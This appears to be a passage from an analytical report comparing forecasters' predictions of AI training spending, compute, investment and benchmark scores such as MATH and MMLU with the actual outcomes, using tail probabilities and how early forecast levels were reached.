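XPT participants also predicted how AI systems would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts gave to four outcomes that have since occurred:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from school mathematics competitions, without multiple-choice answers | 9.3% | 21.4% |
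| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY: multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad: a gold-medal performance by 2025 in the yearly contest for secondary-school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All eight probabilities are below 50%. One such result would mean little, since something with a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven. If the four outcomes were independent, though, a well-calibrated group would see all four land in the top 20.1% of its expectations only about once in 600 tries (0.201⁴ ≈ 0.0016). For the domain experts, whose highest probability was 43.5%, it would happen about once in 28 tries.

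The outcomes were not independent, because one strong language model can raise the record on several tests at once. If the outcomes had always moved together, the superforecasters' result could have happened by chance about one time in five. The evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress is therefore good but not overwhelming, and the evidence that the domain experts did is weaker.

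### Putting dollars, FLOP and test scores on one scale

The Metaculus Pros' forecast of training compute for 2025 was 17 times too low. A forecast of a test score can be too low by that factor only if it is very low, because scores can't exceed 100%. The domain experts' median forecast for MATH at the end of 2024 was 80% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*), so even a perfect score would have been only 1.25 times as high.

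The size of the forecasting error depends on whether we count right or wrong answers. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% for the start of 2025. This was 1.2 times the domain experts' median forecast of 80%, but the best system gave only about a quarter as many wrong answers as they expected (5.2% instead of 20%).

Two other measures work for any quantity. One is the tail probability, meaning the probability forecasters gave to an outcome at least as high as the real one. It is 50% if the median forecast was exactly right, lower if the forecast was too low and higher if it was too high. A tail probability of 3% is as surprising as one of 97%.

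The other measure is how many years early the world reached the median forecast. If forecasters expected a level at the end of 2025 and a developer reached it at the end of 2023, the forecast was two years too late. The comparison below dates training runs by the model's release because benchmark records are dated by publication.

### Tail probabilities for the inputs

The superforecasters' median cost for the largest run up to the end of 2024 was $35 million and their 95th percentile was $70 million. Values in between require an assumption about the shape of the forecast. If its upper half follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, one doubling from the median corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations. An outcome of $50 million, the highest amortised cost, is about half a doubling above the median:

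log₂(50 ÷ 35) × 1.645 ≈ 0.85 standard deviations,

which leaves a tail probability of about 20%. For $40 million it is about 38%. The highest cloud-rental cost, $192 million, is far beyond the 95th percentile, so its tail probability is under 5%. The formula would give a few chances in 100,000, but five percentiles can't support a number that precise.

The superforecasters' forecasts of spending and chip prices together imply a forecast of training compute. By the same method, the probability of compute at least as high as Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 13% if errors in the two forecasts were independent, and 21% if high spending and cheap chips always went together.

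Only the medians are available for the Metaculus forecasts of compute in 2025, so their spread has to be estimated from another forecast. On Metaculus's older compute question, the middle half of the forecast ran from the median divided by about 2.2 to the median multiplied by about 2.2. With that spread, the outcome has a tail probability of about 1% under the Pros' forecast and 4% under the public's. But the older forecast was probably for a nearer date, and people are usually less certain about later dates. Doubling the spread on a logarithmic scale raises the tail probabilities to 11% and 19%.

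The probabilities for investment also depend on an assumed spread. Metaculus displayed a forecast with a median of $290 billion, and its middle half ran from the median divided by about 1.2 to the median multiplied by about 1.2. If that forecast was for 2023, the public gave about a 97% chance that investment would be at least the actual $168 billion. For 2025, the Pros' tail probability is about 9% if their forecast had the same spread and 25% if it had double the spread. The public's is close to 50% with any symmetrical spread, because its median was almost exactly right.

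### How early the forecast levels arrived

GPT-4 passed the superforecasters' median spending forecast of $35 million when OpenAI released it in March 2023, 1.8 years before the forecast date. It did so on both cost measures, though only narrowly on amortised cost. If its true amortised cost was slightly below $35 million, Llama 3.1-405B was probably the first model to pass the median on that measure, only five months before the forecast date.

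The investment dates are approximate because the totals are annual. If investment grew at a steady rate between 2024 and 2025, it reached the Pros' 2025 median about five months early and the public's 2023 median about 1.3 years late.

Forecasters in other contests underestimated results on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. In 2021 Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned predictions from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The median prediction for MATH in mid-2025 was 52%, according to the post that Piper co-drafted. The record was 50.3% in June 2022 and 69.6% a year later, so it passed the forecast between two and three years early. In summer 2022, Hypermind's median prediction for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, so the record passed that forecast at least three months early.

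It is harder to say when AI reached the 80% on MATH that the domain experts forecast. GPT-4 scored 84.3% in August 2023, about 1.4 years before the forecast date, when it could write and run code. Without code, models reached 80% later. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether results that used code should count, because many of the original competitions ban calculators.

| Forecast | Tail probability | Median level reached |
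|---|---|---|
| Spending for 2024, superforecasters, by cloud rental | under 5% | 1.8 years early |
| Spending for 2024, superforecasters, by amortised cost | about 20% | 1.8 years early |
| Compute for 2024, implied by superforecasters' medians | 13% to 21% | 1 year early |
| Compute for 2025, Metaculus Pros | 1% to 11% | 2 years early |
| Compute for 2025, Metaculus public | 4% to 19% | 0.9 years early |
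| Investment for 2023, Metaculus public | about 97% | 1.3 years late |
| Investment for 2025, Metaculus Pros | 9% to 25% | 0.4 years early |
| Investment for 2025, Metaculus public | about 50% | On time |
| MATH for 2024, XPT superforecasters | 9.3% | – |
| MATH for 2024, XPT domain experts | 21.4% | Up to 1.4 years early |
| MATH for mid-2025, Hypermind in 2021 | – | 2 to 3 years early |
| MMLU for 2024, XPT superforecasters | 7.2% | – |
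| MMLU for mid-2023, Hypermind in 2022 | – | At least 0.3 years early |
| Olympiad gold by 2025, XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | – |

The last column favours forecasts with short horizons, because a forecast made two years ahead can hardly be off by more than two years. Dividing each error by the forecast's horizon makes the results more alike. The superforecasters' spending forecast was off by about 80% of its horizon, the Pros' compute forecast by 70% and the 2021 MATH forecast by between 50% and 80%.

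Forecasts of total investment were more accurate than most benchmark forecasts for 2025, but they were much too high for 2023. Forecasts of the cost and compute of the largest training run were about as inaccurate as the benchmark forecasts, and possibly worse.

### How the cost measure changes the ranking

If spending is measured by cloud-rental cost, the superforecasters predicted it less accurately than results on MATH, MMLU or QuALITY, and only the Olympiad result surprised them as much. If it is measured by amortised cost, they predicted it as accurately as QuALITY, their best benchmark. If Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1-405B is too high and the record was GPT-4's $40 million, they predicted spending more accurately than results on any of the four tests. Counting Grok 3 for 2024 would reverse this.

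Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, a separate question with yearly deadlines, offers some support for the higher costs. Metaculus resolved one of the years at $178 million, close to the rental estimate for Gemini Ultra and more than three times any amortised estimate for a model released before 2025. The median forecast was about $128 million, and the middle half of forecasts ran from $60 million to $214 million, so those forecasters did reasonably well. The display doesn't show which year this was or when the forecasts were made, and the forecasters may have known much more than the XPT's participants did.

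The tail probabilities may also come from different calculations. The domain experts' 95th percentile for MATH was 95%, so the probability of a score of at least 94.8% should be just above 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 21.4%. It may have accepted a lower score than Metaculus did, perhaps because of different rules about tools. Or it may have averaged individual forecasters' probabilities, in which case a few very high forecasts could raise the average well above the figure implied by the group's median percentiles.

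If the Institute averaged individual forecasts to get the benchmark probabilities, those probabilities look better than they would under the method used here for spending. Averaging the spending forecasts too might raise the superforecasters' probability of a run costing at least $192 million from under 5% to closer to the probabilities they gave the benchmark results. Their spending forecast would still be poor when measured by rental cost, but it might be no worse than their forecasts for MATH and MMLU.

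### Too few questions and different experts

The comparison depends on four benchmark outcomes and a handful of input questions, and the errors in the benchmark and input forecasts are linked. GPT-4 alone passed the median forecast for spending and set records on MATH and MMLU, so treating these as three separate forecasting failures would exaggerate the evidence. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would produce many more outcomes to compare.

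The comparison is most reliable for superforecasters, although only 31 or 32 of them answered each input question. Among experts, the published input forecasts come from the whole group, but the benchmark probabilities come only from AI specialists.

The median spending forecast across all experts was $60 million, which implies a probability above 50% of spending at least as much as the amortised record, but below 50% for the rental record. The domain experts' probabilities for the benchmark results were all below 50%. Experts may have forecast spending better than benchmarks, at least by amortised cost, but the difference could also come from who answered, because the spending median includes all experts and the benchmark probabilities include only domain experts. Hadshar expected readers to disagree about how much weight each type of expert deserves.

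### What other tournaments found

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run the AI Progress Tournament, an earlier tournament with many more questions. It offered cash prizes and had 111 questions that looked from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had clear outcomes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each outcome fell in the crowd's forecast, which gives the same information as a tail probability. If the crowd was unbiased, the outcomes should be spread evenly from the bottom of its forecasts to the top.

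Prieto found no overall bias across the questions, but the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that result could be chance. The gap between benchmarks and the other types of question was statistically significant, though less clearly for the economic ones.

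This need not contradict the later tournaments, in which forecasters underestimated compute as well, because the computing questions here covered different things, such as the total speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the best computing per dollar from a GPU. Prieto doubted that the supercomputer list has much to do with AI, since those machines mostly run scientific simulations and some of the fastest have no GPUs. Total supercomputer capacity could grow slowly while one company built a far larger cluster for training.

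The GPU questions are closer to the XPT's question on chip prices. On the GPU questions, Metaculus users tended to expect faster progress than occurred, while on chip prices the XPT's superforecasters expected too little progress. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 may explain part of the Metaculus error, and the outdated Wikipedia article explains much of the superforecasters' error. Both errors are weak evidence of how well people forecast hardware in general.

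Most of the tournament's questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or soon after, so it hardly covers the boom. Prieto found that the crowd's accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Outcomes fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th, so when it was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The XPT superforecasters' range for spending was also too narrow, but they erred in the other direction.

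By 2025, some forecasters had become much better at benchmarks but not at money. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for five benchmarks and for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI:

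| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
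| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Revenue is not an input, but it helps pay for inputs, and the forecasters underestimated it for two reasons. The starting value was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. The Metaculus forecasts of training compute also started too low and assumed too little growth.

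Measured in time, the revenue forecast was about as far off as the Cybench forecast. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion, the companies passed $16 billion about seven months into the year, five months earlier than forecast. If Cybench scores rose evenly, they passed the forecast level at about the same point. At this speed of growth, both errors amounted to less than half a year, although a twofold error in revenue sounds much larger than an error of 20 percentage points on Cybench.

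### Whether low input forecasts led to low benchmark forecasts

The post that Piper co-drafted argues that forecasters were underestimating future spending on training, and that this spending would probably produce another surprising jump in AI capabilities. Someone who expects small training runs should also expect low benchmark scores. If this explained the XPT's results, the benchmark errors would be a consequence of the input errors.

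Google's Minerva doesn't fit this explanation well. When researchers introduced the MATH benchmark in 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. Hypermind's forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The day before the deadline, Google published Minerva's score of 50.3%.

The extra training that turned PaLM into Minerva used 26 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that took

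6 × 5.4 × 10¹¹ × 2.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP,

about 3% of what PaLM had already used. Epoch AI's higher total for Minerva implies about 8%. Most of the improvement over PaLM came from better data and from the way Google's researchers used the finished model. They had it write out its reasoning, answer each problem many times and submit the most common answer.

PaLM itself was still necessary, or at least helpful. It took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, the largest language model when MATH came out, and a forecaster in 2021 might not have expected a model that large within a year. But even if she had correctly predicted PaLM's compute, she would probably not have predicted 50% accuracy on MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better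 methods, so a forecaster who trusted it would have raised her forecast only slightly.

The MMLU result from the same contest is similar. Forecasters expected the record to rise from GPT-3's 44% to 57% by June 2022, and it reached about 68%. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% with about twice GPT-3's compute and a quarter of PaLM's because it balanced model size and data better. Forecasters could therefore have underestimated the MMLU gain even if they had predicted the size of the largest training run perfectly.

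Minerva and Chinchilla can't explain the XPT's final errors, however, because both appeared before forecasting closed. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score that Minerva had just reached or was about to reach. Steinhardt thinks they either didn't anticipate Minerva or didn't have time to account for it. By October they had raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the earlier contest as a warning against underestimating progress. Their remaining error was about progress after October, for which scale was more important.

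GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU came mainly from scaling up, in Steinhardt's judgement. OpenAI had not trained it specially for the test and showed it only five example questions. For MATH, he made a rough breakdown of the rise from Minerva's score to 69.6%, which OpenAI's researchers reached with a version of GPT-4 in 2023:

| Source of the change | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Larger model | +5 |
| More training data | +2 |
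| Better balance between model size and data, as in Chinchilla | +4 |
| Training on the model's own correct, step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| Less specialised mathematical data than Minerva | −1 |
| Total | +18 |

Only the first two rows, which total 7 of the 18 points, come directly from a larger training run. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that an accurate forecast of compute would have removed less than half of the surprise on MATH, and probably a larger share of the surprise on MMLU.

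Steinhardt's predictions are further evidence that benchmark forecasts can be accurate even when input forecasts are wrong. In July 2022 he predicted the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Yet he was unsure whether anyone would use a larger model for MATH, and expected one to add only a couple of points. He got close by listing several possible improvements and assuming that some would happen. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did on the two tests, but a few months later the site's public forecasters underestimated the largest training run of 2023.

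Forecasters still underestimated mathematics results after GPT-4 was released. In August 2023, five months after the release, Metaculus's median forecast for the best MATH score by the end of 2024 was 88.9%. The actual figure was 94.8%. Forecasts for the Olympiad were also too low. A forecaster could have predicted the size of the largest training run without foreseeing how much the newer, reward-based stage of training would help with mathematics.

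Secrecy may explain why the XPT's forecasts were wrong on both inputs and benchmarks. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one participant wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Most participants knew neither that score nor the size of the training run behind it. They therefore started from outdated values for both, and would have forecast both too low even if they had made the two forecasts independently.

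Comparing individual participants would better test whether low spending forecasts caused low benchmark forecasts. If they did, participants who expected more expensive training runs should also have expected higher scores than others with the same knowledge of recent results. On average, experts forecast higher spending and higher scores than superforecasters, which fits this explanation. But AI specialists were also more likely to have heard of Minerva before submitting their first forecasts, which would have raised their MATH forecasts whatever they thought about spending.
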